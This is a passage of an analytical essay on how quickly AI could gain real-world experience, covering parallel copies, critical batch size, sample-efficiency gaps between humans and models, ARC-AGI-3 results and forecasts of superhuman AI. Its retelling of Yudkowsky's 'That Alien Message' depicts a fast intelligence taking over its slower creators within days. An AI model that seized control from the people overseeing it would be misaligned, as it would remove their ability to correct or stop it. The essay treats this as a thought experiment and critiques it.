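Management is harder still, because the outcome depends on what colleagues and customers believe and how they react. Language models could play these people, and a machine might learn something from thousands of difficult conversations with them. But it would be learning how the models portray people, and it would need real colleagues to find out where the portrayal is wrong. Kahneman and Klein identified a further problem in politics, where long-term events follow hardly any stable pattern. Even a simulator that reproduced past elections perfectly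 might teach a machine little about the next one.

### Whole societies at high speed

In his paper, Spigler imagines a group of AI systems with general intelligence living in a simulated world that runs faster than ours, rather like Hutter's society of software people. They do research and use it to build faster computers, which speed up their world further. Thousands or millions of years of civilization could pass for them in a very short time for us. Spigler calls the start of this runaway process the Temporal Singularity. The process does not require the minds to become cleverer, as long as their world keeps getting faster.

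The idea assumes that general AI is possible and that each mind would need about 10¹⁶ calculations a second to think at human speed. A hundred such minds in real time, or ten at ten times human speed, would need 10¹⁸ calculations a second. A hundred at a thousand times human speed would need 10²¹. Spigler expected the largest supercomputers to reach this range between 2020 and 2040, and the first machine passed the lower figure in 2022. But he treated the computation needed to simulate the world around the minds as negligible, which is reasonable for a society of mathematicians but much less so for one that has to develop medicines.

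Spigler accepts that the society would need the outside world for experimental data, manufacturing and maintenance, and that this might limit how much faster it could go. He suggests that it could alternate between fast work inside the simulation and tests outside, feeding the test results back in. Each round would then take at least as long as its outside tests, however many centuries passed inside.

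## Many copies learning at once

A slow test in the outside world takes just as long for a fast machine, but a thousand copies of that machine can run a thousand different tests in the same time. If each copy spends one day in the world and one model learns from all of them, that model gains about 2.7 years of experience in a day.

Developers can combine the copies' experience in two ways. The copies can send recordings of what they did to a central model that trains on all the recordings, much as AlphaZero learned from 5,000 games at once. Or each copy can calculate how its own experience should change the model's stored numbers, and the training program then applies the average of these changes to every copy.

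### A thousand first days

Pooling one day's experience from a thousand copies of a machine differs from giving one copy a thousand days. Suppose a company puts a thousand copies to work as shop assistants and combines their experience only at closing time. They all start with the same knowledge, so many of them probably make the same mistakes on the first morning, and none can benefit from the others until the next day. All the experience the company combines that evening comes from a first day on the job. A single assistant with a thousand days in one shop would know which customers come back, and on day 300 it might have tried something that made sense only because of what happened on day 299.

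The copies catch up quickly in some respects. On the second morning, each copy knows what happened in a thousand shops, so its second day should be much more productive than a human beginner's. How much calendar time this saves depends on how often the copies must learn one lesson before they can learn another.

### Thirty years of experience in less than thirty years

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has discussed this question in connection with his essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. That anchor comes from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a brain from birth to adulthood. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra called these *subjective* years, meaning years as the learner lives them, however fast the computer runs. She gave this estimate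 a weight of 5% in her forecast.

Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model roughly equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and the others do seven other things. Byrnes then asks whether anyone could combine what they learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn. Byrnes expects people who work in machine learning to say yes, since they have done this for years, and biologists to say no, since brains did not evolve to merge.

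Byrnes adopted the biologists' answer as a worst case for his essay, but his own view is somewhere in between. Some subjects must be learned in order, as a pupil needs multiplication to understand exponentiation, and exponentiation to understand more advanced mathematics, but trucks and baking can be learned in either order. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that thirty subjective years of experience would fit into fewer than thirty years lived one after another, though he does not know how many fewer, if the copies study sufficiently different subjects and merge and separate again often enough.

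The biologists' answer is weak evidence, because animals couldn't copy or merge their brains even if their way of learning allowed it. The success of today's training methods doesn't settle the question either, because Byrnes is considering a future machine that learns more like a brain.

### The longest chain in one profession

We can make the question more precise by listing what someone in a particular profession has to learn and which lessons depend on others. The table does this for a structural engineer. The durations are invented, but the method would work with real ones.

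| Lesson | Lessons needed first | Duration at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mathematics up to calculus | none | 3 years |
| B. Mechanics | A | 1 year |
| C. Testing concrete and steel | none | 6 months |
| D. Drawing and design software | none | 6 months |
| E. Analysing structures | B | 1 year |
| F. Building regulations | none | 1 year |
| G. Working with clients and builders | none | 2 years |
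| H. A first building, from design to use | C, D, E, F | 2 years |
| I. A second building that corrects the first | G, H | 2 years |

One learner taking these lessons one at a time needs thirteen years. The longest chain, A → B → E → H → I, takes nine years, so no number of copies can finish sooner. Two copies are enough to finish in nine years, because the second can take lessons C, D, F and G in four years and pass on what it learned before the first needs it.

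Faster thinking changes which chain is longest. Suppose the machine thinks a thousand times faster than a human and lessons A, B, D, E and F are all desk work. Those lessons then take less than a week in total. If the other lessons take as long as before, the longest chain becomes C → H → I, at four and a half years. Faster thinking and pooling therefore work better together than either does alone, although the second building still has to come after the first.

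The table treats each lesson as indivisible. In practice, a hundred copies could each work through different exercises in mechanics and share what they learned. AI developers have studied for years how much time that saves, because they face the question whenever they decide how many chips to use.

### Steps and examples

In ordinary training, a model changes in *steps*. At each step, the training program takes a *batch* of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's stored numbers, and applies the average change. In a small batch, much of that average is due to chance. Adding examples makes it more accurate, but once the batch is huge, more examples hardly improve it.

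McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this happens. They defined a *noise scale*, which in its simplest form is the variance of the changes that individual examples would make to the model, divided by the squared size of the average change. If *B* is the number of examples in a batch and 𝓑 is the noise scale, a step achieves 1/(1 + 𝓑/*B*) of the largest improvement possible in a single step. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the maximum, and one ten times larger achieves 91%.

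Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* that the model needs to reach a given level of skill:

(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1)(*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1.

Here *S*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest steps a run can take with unlimited examples, and *E*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest examples it can use with unlimited steps. If a run takes 10% more than the fewest steps, the first bracket is 0.1, so the second must be 10 and the run needs eleven times the fewest examples. The ratio *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ is the *critical batch size*, at which a run needs twice the fewest steps and twice the fewest examples.

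| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to fewest | Examples, relative to fewest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Ten times as many copies make learning almost ten times as fast well below the critical size, but make almost no difference well above it. OpenAI got a 2.5-fold gain from eight times as much Dota 2 data per update, which the formula predicts if the smaller batch was a little under half the critical size.

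The formula fitted most of the eight tasks that McCandlish and his co-authors tested, although they admit that its derivation relies on unfounded assumptions. The critical batch size ranged from 20 examples, for a small network that reproduced pictures of house numbers, to more than ten million moments of play for Dota 2, for which they found only a lower limit. They expect harder tasks to have larger critical sizes, because the examples have less in common. A very large number of copies could therefore presumably benefit from pooling their experience of a task as varied as a human profession.

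### What newer measurements change

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data a model learns from and hardly changes with the size of the model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, agree, and found that it grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data. So if a model has to learn from a hundred times as much text, developers can use batches about ten times as large, but the minimum number of steps also rises about tenfold.

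The critical size also changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it by continuing to train partly trained models with batches of different sizes. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents. Many copies are therefore of little use to a model that has just started training. By starting with small batches and enlarging them twice, the researchers trained a model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps. They also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude, so it does not reliably predict how many copies would help.

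More basically, the 2018 formula implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of data, which is false in practice. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied a now common training method that keeps the size of the adjustments constant for most of the run. Smaller batches needed less data to reach low levels of skill but more to reach higher ones, and below a certain batch size the model could not reach a given higher level at all. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports both a minimum batch size and a minimum number of steps for a different kind of language model. Under these training methods, pooling many examples at each step may be necessary as well as faster.

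Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a replacement formula in which a model's error has separate terms for its size, the batch size and the number of steps. Enlarging the batch reduces only the batch term, so the error from having too few steps remains. For one large set of training runs, the formula implies that the best way to use a hundred times as much data is to make batches about 14 times as large and take about seven times as many steps. These figures are approximate, because the fitted numbers differ considerably between the two sets of runs he used. The revised accounts still require a minimum number of steps, however much experience is processed in parallel.

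### When each round needs new experience

Even if pre-training requires many steps, they take little calendar time because the text already exists. Trinity Large took a step about every twenty seconds. The time between steps is much longer if the copies have to gather new experience before each one.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved a minimum number of rounds of learning for a simplified version of this case. In each round, the learner sends out a set of strategies and collects a large number of attempts before revising the strategies. Each attempt has *H* stages, and the learner can reach a later stage only by acting sensibly in the earlier ones. The paper gives the example of medicine, where patients may abandon a treatment if its first stage does not work, leaving too few people from whom to learn about the second.

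For the hardest problems of this kind, the number of rounds is at least proportional to *H*/log(*NH*), where *N* is the number of attempts per round and the base of the logarithm, *d*, measures the problem's complexity. If *H* is 100, *d* is 10 and each round has a million attempts, this comes to 100/8, or about 13 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. Making a million times as many attempts per round reduces this only to 100/14, or about seven. Learning in a single round is possible in theory, but the number of attempts required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

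This result is for the worst case. Huang and colleagues note that learners may need fewer rounds if they can start at many different stages instead of always at the beginning. Human records can help in this way, as they did for AlphaStar.

### A fleet of cars and a thousand workers

Pooling experience is most useful when a lesson takes a long time to learn only because the relevant events are rare. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars drives ten hours a day, and a certain kind of near-accident happens once per 100,000 hours of driving. A single car would encounter it about once in 27 years, but the fleet would encounter it about every ten days. If the engineers want to see ten cases before they trust a correction, each round of correction and testing takes about 100 days. A fleet ten times larger would cut that to ten days.

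A larger fleet would let engineers measure more accurately how a sensor performs after five years of road salt, but not any sooner.

Forethought's figure of 300 years of experience from a thousand workers in four months uses the same multiplication, but it counts years of employment, and people don't work all day. At forty hours a week for 17 weeks, the thousand people would work 680,000 hours, or about 116 years of waking life. The 300-year figure is still the right one to compare with an employee's career.

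Unlike a thousand copies of the same beginner, the thousand workers have the advantage of being at different points in their careers. If they range from their first month to their thirtieth year, the recordings cover every stage of the job. A thousand households with children of all ages would likewise show what teenagers are like on the first day of recording. Developers can therefore avoid some of the waiting by recording people at different stages.

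This works less well for connecting an action with its result. A surgeon's recordings from one summer may include patients with new implants and others with five-year-old ones, but they are different patients, and the older implants may be of an older design. If a design is new this year, no patient has had it for five years. Developers also can't pool records that firms refuse to share, or find a thousand recordings of a job that only one person does.

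### A million years of thought in a month

The largest numbers in this debate are totals of thinking time. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher in October 2027, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Together they would do about 18.8 million person-years of thinking per year, or about 1.6 million a month. A team of a hundred people would need nearly 16,000 years to match one month of that.

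The date in *AI 2027* was tentative. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who worked on the scenario, says the team saw its timing as close to the most likely year. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a somewhat later median estimate by the time the team published it.

The total also depends on how well the copies can divide up the work. Each copy has thought for at most 4.75 years by the end of the month, so a problem that takes one mind ten years of successive steps is still unsolved unless the copies can break it up. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the month's work would equal about 270 years of work by the hundred-person team, which is less than a fiftieth of the first figure.

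Experience of the world has to be counted separately. If the company could send all 330,000 copies out to work among people for the month, together they would gain 27,500 years of real-time experience, but no copy would have more than a month of it. They could pour 330,000 batches of concrete on the first day and read the results on the twenty-ninth, but the month would end before they could test a second round based on those results.

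They would probably gain much less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes this stage as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. It predicts that AI companies will release few new models to the public during this period, because they would rather use their resources to make faster progress. The copies would then have little contact with customers, patients or builders. They could run experiments on AI software, but their computers would also complete only a month's worth of those.

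## How much experience a learner needs

Learners differ in sample efficiency, which is how much they learn from a given amount of experience. A month with customers could teach one learner a trade, while another would have hardly started. To measure sample efficiency, we have to fix a task, a starting point and a standard of performance, then count how much experience a learner needs to reach that standard from that starting point.

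The formula for learning time assumed that a machine needs as much experience as a human. If it needs *k* times as much, the waiting and the thinking both grow by that factor:

*T* = *kH*[*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*].

The table applies this to twenty years of human learning and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human.

| Experience needed, relative to a human (*k*) | Nothing world-paced (*w* = 0) | A tenth world-paced (*w* = 0.1) | All world-paced (*w* = 1) |
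|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 hours | 74 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 7 days | 2.02 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 20 years | 2,018 years | 20,000 years |

Thinking a thousand times faster makes up for needing a thousand times more experience only if none of that experience is world-paced. If all of it comes in real time, the fast machine takes a thousand times as long as the human. Copies could help, because 10,000 of them would together gain 20,000 years of experience in two years, but only if the lessons did not have to be learned in a long sequence. A machine that needed only a tenth of a human's experience would need 90% less time in every column.

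### Teenagers, cars and words

The usual example is driving. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, writes in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) puts the figure at up to 100 hours and notes that the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, had logged millions of hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, another 2026 essay, reports about 200 million miles for Waymo on public roads and 10 billion for Tesla's customers using its supervised self-driving software. The table converts these distances to hours at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour.

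| Fleet | Hours driven | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 71 times |
| Tesla | 333 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Dwarkesh claims that a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude remains even if we count everything a teenager has experienced since birth. Tesla's figure fits this claim but Waymo's does not. However, Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting three billion of them would bring its ratio to about a thousand. All these figures probably exaggerate the gap because they count every mile the cars have driven, including many driven after the cars had learned to drive. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is also not yet a very safe driver, while a robotaxi company can't deploy cars that drive like beginners.

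Language models train on far more text than the number of words a person encounters, and the gap is similar to the one between Trinity Large and a twelve-year-old. Dwarkesh calls it close to a millionfold, but he also estimates that a person encounters 200 million words by adulthood and that a model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which implies a ratio of at least 50,000.

### What a teenager brings to the first lesson

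*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most comparisons of how much experience humans and neural networks need are unfair, because the human has prior knowledge and the network starts from nothing. A teenager learning to drive already knows that objects persist, that roads continue round corners and that pedestrians avoid cars. The essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by replacing recognizable objects with plain blocks. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Removing the meanings of objects had little effect on a learning program that had never relied on them.

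The essay also estimates that by age twelve, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains, though much of the visual information is repetitive.

Steven Byrnes points out in reply to the essay, however, that people born blind or deaf grow up about as intelligent as anyone else. Gwern makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't explain much of the human advantage. Gwern also considers whether children learn quickly because they can choose what to explore and ask about. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but he isn't very impressed by what children actually choose.

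Evolution is the other obvious candidate. Dwarkesh replies that genes cannot store anything like a trained network, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes while leading models take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, at two bits for each of its three billion letters. It could still contain an excellent learning method and drives, such as curiosity, that steer a child towards useful experience. If so, a machine's designers would have to find an equivalent method, but the machine would not have to repeat evolution.

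Byrnes offers a fairer test. Suppose a general-purpose learning program spent eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then thirty hours driving. He says that no existing program would then drive like a human, because otherwise somebody would have taken this much easier route to self-driving cars. The essay's author replies that there is a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing program could do it with about two years of varied real driving. Two years of driving around the clock would be 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a sixteen-year-old's waking life but several hundred times a teenager's practice at the wheel.

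### The data black hole

Dwarkesh argues more broadly that AI has improved mainly because developers have supplied more and better data, and it is not clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He treats reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because a model's successful attempts become examples for it to learn from. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so developers also pay experts to demonstrate each skill. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, even for jobs such as polishing Word documents.

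His evidence is partly indirect. He cites a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, and argues that laggards catch up quickly because they can copy data, though not training tricks, by querying a rival's model. But laggards can also learn tricks from published papers or hire people who know them, so we can't tell from the short lag whether data or tricks matter more.

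He also argues that larger models will not close the gap. The standard formula comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on a model called Chinchilla. It gives a model's prediction error as

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *N* is the number of stored numbers in the model, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger model reduces only the second term, and more data reduces only the third. When developers divide their computing budget between the two as well as possible, the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error. It would then need less data by that factor raised to the power 1/β. With the paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold, which Dwarkesh rounds to ten.

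The saving is greater for a model that is small for the amount of text it reads, as many are because small models cost less to run. If the size term is four times the data term, an infinite model could manage with about 300 times less data, which is still far short of 50,000 times. But a model that is too small can't reach a given standard however much data it gets, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that this is a large part of the problem with cars. Tesla's current car computer has room for a network of at most about 32 billion stored numbers, whereas the brain has some 150 trillion connections between cells. The comparison is crude, but a gap that large makes driving a poor guide to how much experience a machine would need if it did not have to fit in a car.

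One of Dwarkesh's readers objects that prediction error is an unfair measure, since language models already predict text better than people do. A human who has heard 200 million words speaks fluently but would be bad at guessing the next token of a patent application. So the formula gives the amount of text a model needs to predict text at a superhuman level, which may be much more than it needs to speak competently.

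Dwarkesh's better argument is that even after their basic education, models still need the equivalent of a hundred professors to learn a new skill, while someone who already programs can learn another programming language without that much help. Opponents reply that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Both can be right because they describe different kinds of learning. Developers use large amounts of data to permanently change a model's stored numbers, while reading a manual changes only the information the model is working with at the moment.

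AI can be profitable despite poor sample efficiency. Dwarkesh points out that a company can train a model once at enormous expense and spread the cost over billions of uses. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, thinks the field should therefore build on what models do well instead of imitating the brain. Dwarkesh answers that if inefficient models are already this useful, models that also learned like humans would be far more powerful.

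### Ways to need less

Better training can get more out of the same text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that going through a text four times helps a model almost as much as reading four times as much new text. It also describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who, before giving a model any language, trained it to predict how grids of cells change under simple hidden rules. The model had to infer each rule from the pattern. After about 160 million tokens of this warm-up, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. A warm-up on ten times as much web text helped less. The gain is small compared with a gap of thousands of times, but it is striking because the grids contained no facts about the world.

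A model can also learn without any change to its stored numbers. In *in-context learning*, it uses the instructions and examples in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. A part of the network called attention lets earlier examples affect how it handles later ones. Long training thus produces a quick learner, as it did with the robot hand that adapted to a particular cube. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) describes how, in early systems, networks that had learned how to learn needed far less data than general-purpose training methods but worked only within a limited domain.

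Second Thoughts questioned in 2025 whether language models really learn this way. If they did, they should have been able to solve abstract puzzles whose rule a person can see from two or three examples, but at the time they often failed. Perhaps the examples only triggered something the model had already learned in training. Later models do much better on unfamiliar games, so the earlier failures are now weak evidence for this suspicion. It is still hard, though, to prove that any puzzle is entirely new to a model trained on so much text.

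Replay and synthetic data let a learner use one real event many times. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It built a model of the game, planned its moves inside that model, and re-evaluated old recordings as it improved. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where the human benchmark is 1. It beat the benchmark in 15 of 26 games but scored very poorly where rewards were rare. In Private Eye, for example, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for the human.

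More recent evidence points the same way. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft program, had 2,500 hours of video, but it learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions even when only 100 of those hours included the players' key presses. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to write new documents related to existing ones. Adding these documents to a model's training data gave up to about 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much original text would have given.

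Byrnes objects that such tricks have little to do with how humans and machines compare, because a program that plays a hundred real games and millions of imaginary ones still needs millions of games to learn. This is a fair point about what makes brains special. But a fast machine can play the imaginary games quickly, so the time it needs depends mainly on the hundred real ones. Replay replaces waiting with computation, which helps a learner that has a lot of computing power but few chances to act.

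*Continual learning* means that a system keeps improving while it works, as an employee does. The simplest way to achieve this is to keep adjusting the model's stored numbers after its release. Second Thoughts points out that when it was written, models stayed fixed after release, so each new task was like their first hour in the job. The usual way of training on tasks also yields only about one bit of information per attempt, which is whether it succeeded. If each task is a month-long project, that is about twelve bits a year. A human project manager learns far more in a month because they also learn from the reasons for each setback.

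The evidence is thinnest for this route. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* mentions a method by Tandon and colleagues (2025) in which a model updates its weights as it reads, with an effect similar to in-context learning. This falls short of a machine getting better at a job over a year. Developers would also need to keep what an accounting assistant learns about accounting, discard what it learns about particular clients, and combine the accounting knowledge with what other copies have learned.

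### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions. It must find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones the organizers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions.

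The score depends on how many actions the player takes. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out, a completed level earns

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the upper-median number among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. If people need 20 actions, a system that takes 40 earns 25% for the level and one that takes 200 earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, a system that matches humans on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Beating humans on those three would not help, because the rules cap the score at the weighted share of levels completed.

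When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one, used for that result, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A second harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, and 96.7% with its reasoning setting turned off.

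| System and harness | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at release | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves reasoning | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The two September figures suggest that much of what looks like slow learning is forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar result in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress older material. A player who forgets why a move failed has to try it again, and each repeated move lowers the score.

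In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This presumably describes the higher-scoring runs, since a system that efficient could hardly score as low as 62.7%. The result is strong evidence against the view that language models cannot learn anything new from a few attempts. But the score covers only the last stage of learning. It leaves out Astra's training before its first game, which was far longer than any childhood.

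*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that thinking time does not count either. A system could think for a year between two moves without losing a point. This scoring suits a fast thinker in a slow world, where the number of trials matters more than the thought behind each one. But the games respond at once, always obey their rules, and never require the player to win anyone's trust. They are also short, so they don't test whether a system retains what it learns for months. The human baseline comes from first-time players, so a perfect score means learning as efficiently as a capable beginner, not becoming an expert.

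### Whether a good way of learning works everywhere

If AI researchers, human or artificial, find a sample-efficient way to learn digital tasks, Forethought expects it to work for physical and social tasks too, including nursing. It thinks people who doubt this confuse a trained network, which usually transfers badly, with the method that trained it, which may transfer very well. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered each game. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Engineers developed the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for text, and it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control.

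The first two examples show that methods can be general, but not that they stay efficient across domains. AlphaZero's method needed 44 million games to learn chess. It also relied on exact rules and a clear winner, and a hospital ward has neither. AlphaStar learned StarCraft well only with the help of human recordings, even though StarCraft is also a game. Transformers work for robots, but Dwarkesh says that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

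Generality also probably conflicts somewhat with efficiency. A learner can manage with few examples if it starts with the right expectations, but expectations that are right for one field may be wrong for another. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of older image networks that processed a picture through a small sliding window, which built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears. That assumption saved much training on pictures but would not help with a tax return. EfficientZero V2 illustrates the problem within a single field, since the same method learned some Atari games far better than the human benchmark and others hardly at all.

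The human brain is the best of the three examples because the same kind of brain can learn surgery or bookkeeping, and it needs far less text than a language model. *Limits to Learning* argues that most human achievement comes instead from culture, because people imitate what earlier generations discovered by trial and error and would not get far alone. That explains why early humans didn't develop string theory, but it doesn't count against transfer, since a modern student can still learn the subject from books with a brain that evolved for something else. A machine would have the same books.

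Forethought proposes that developers refine a new method on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns specialized accounting software, the game World of Warcraft or an awkward government computer system. Success across such different tasks would be good evidence that the method had not been tailored to one of them. Developers could also check a few real-world tasks along the way, which evolution could not do in advance. But nearly all the digital tasks would give quick feedback, so success on them would be little evidence that the method can learn when results take years.

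### The least a learner could need

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how little experience a learner might need. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are one in a thousand. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending about four million bits over a month and a half, and then stop for ten years. The bits are a frame of video from a universe with different physics. Humanity spends decades studying a handful of frames and works out much of that physics. The senders live far more slowly than humans. After the two make contact, humans take over within three of the senders' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

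Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. In theory, a bit of data eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty well-chosen bits could single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and a photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

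titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that those frames don't contain the evidence. Two apples side by side fall at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. Newton's formula gives a pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart of less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with programs that include neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

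The reply defeats the claim about the apple if the claim is that the machine could find good grounds for general relativity. It works less well if Yudkowsky meant only that the machine would think of the theory as one possibility among many, since mathematicians often invent structures before anyone has a use for them. But an engineer has to know which possibility is true. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives a simpler example: if someone with three siblings tells you only that the first is male and the second female, you can't work out the sex of the third, however intelligent you are. The paper adds that even when the data do contain an answer, extracting it may take more computation than anyone could carry out, so real learners probably stay well short of the theoretical limit.

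The story also depends on new facts. The physicists have to wait ten years for the third frame, which leads them to make a major revision to their theory. Later they get onto the aliens' internet, read the aliens' physics papers and have alien laboratories mix the chemicals. They learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, but they still rely on the aliens having done them.

A machine in our world would start with much more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. Evidence scattered through existing papers on metals, bone and older implants might be enough for it to predict how a new implant will fail, without testing it on any patients. But the implant might instead fail because of a reaction in the body that nobody has yet recorded. Somebody would then have to try it and wait, as with a drug's undiscovered side effects. Nobody can tell beforehand how many of the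 remaining questions in medicine, or in most other fields, can be answered from existing evidence.

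## Whether human-scale knowledge or superhuman capability comes first

A machine could become superhuman at something else, such as designing AI software, without answering many of those questions. How much slow experience delays superhuman AI therefore depends on which skills have to come first. People hold three main views about this.

On the *breadth-first* view, machines learn roughly what competent humans know in most kinds of work before they become superhuman. Work that is slow to learn, such as nursing and plant breeding, therefore delays superhuman AI. On the *research-first* view, machines become superhuman at AI research while they still know little about most jobs, and their successors learn those jobs afterwards. Slow learning then delays only the skills that require it. On the *piecemeal* view, machines pass humans at chess in one decade, at programming in another and at nursing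 later still, so it makes little sense to ask when AI as a whole reached human level.

The last two views overlap, because AI research is one skill among many. Someone who expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first also expects uneven progress, but thinks this would greatly speed up progress in other skills.

### Hall's stages and his forecast

Hall expected AI to develop piecemeal at first and breadth-first later. In 2007 he thought it was just moving from the "hypohuman" phase, below human level, into the diahuman phase, in which its abilities cross the human range at different times. He expected the main development of the diahuman phase to be machines that learn for themselves and, by the end of it, decide what they need to learn.

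Fast self-improvement comes much later in this scheme. An epihuman AI would match a thousand very bright people, the same number of top people Hall estimated were working on the core questions of AI. It could therefore improve itself only about as fast as the field was already improving, and it would have to give up paid work to do so. Only a hyperhuman AI, which Hall pictures as a thousand epihuman AIs tightly joined, would soon improve itself much faster than humans could. By then, machines could already stand in for whole companies or academic fields.

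Hall expected AI secretaries and truck drivers to come before AI programmers because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. He still thought a well-designed AI could probably program better than a human of otherwise similar ability. The order turned out differently, and programming became one of the first professional skills at which AI was strong.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) suggests why. Most writing about a job describes the work, but a program's code is the work itself, so a model that learns to predict code is practising the task. A truck driver leaves no comparable record on the internet. However, Hall's prediction was about whole jobs, and Reed notes that even superb coding agents can't yet fully replace a software engineer. The forecast was wrong about which skills would improve first, but it is too early to say which jobs AI will be able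 to take over first.

### When the explosion starts

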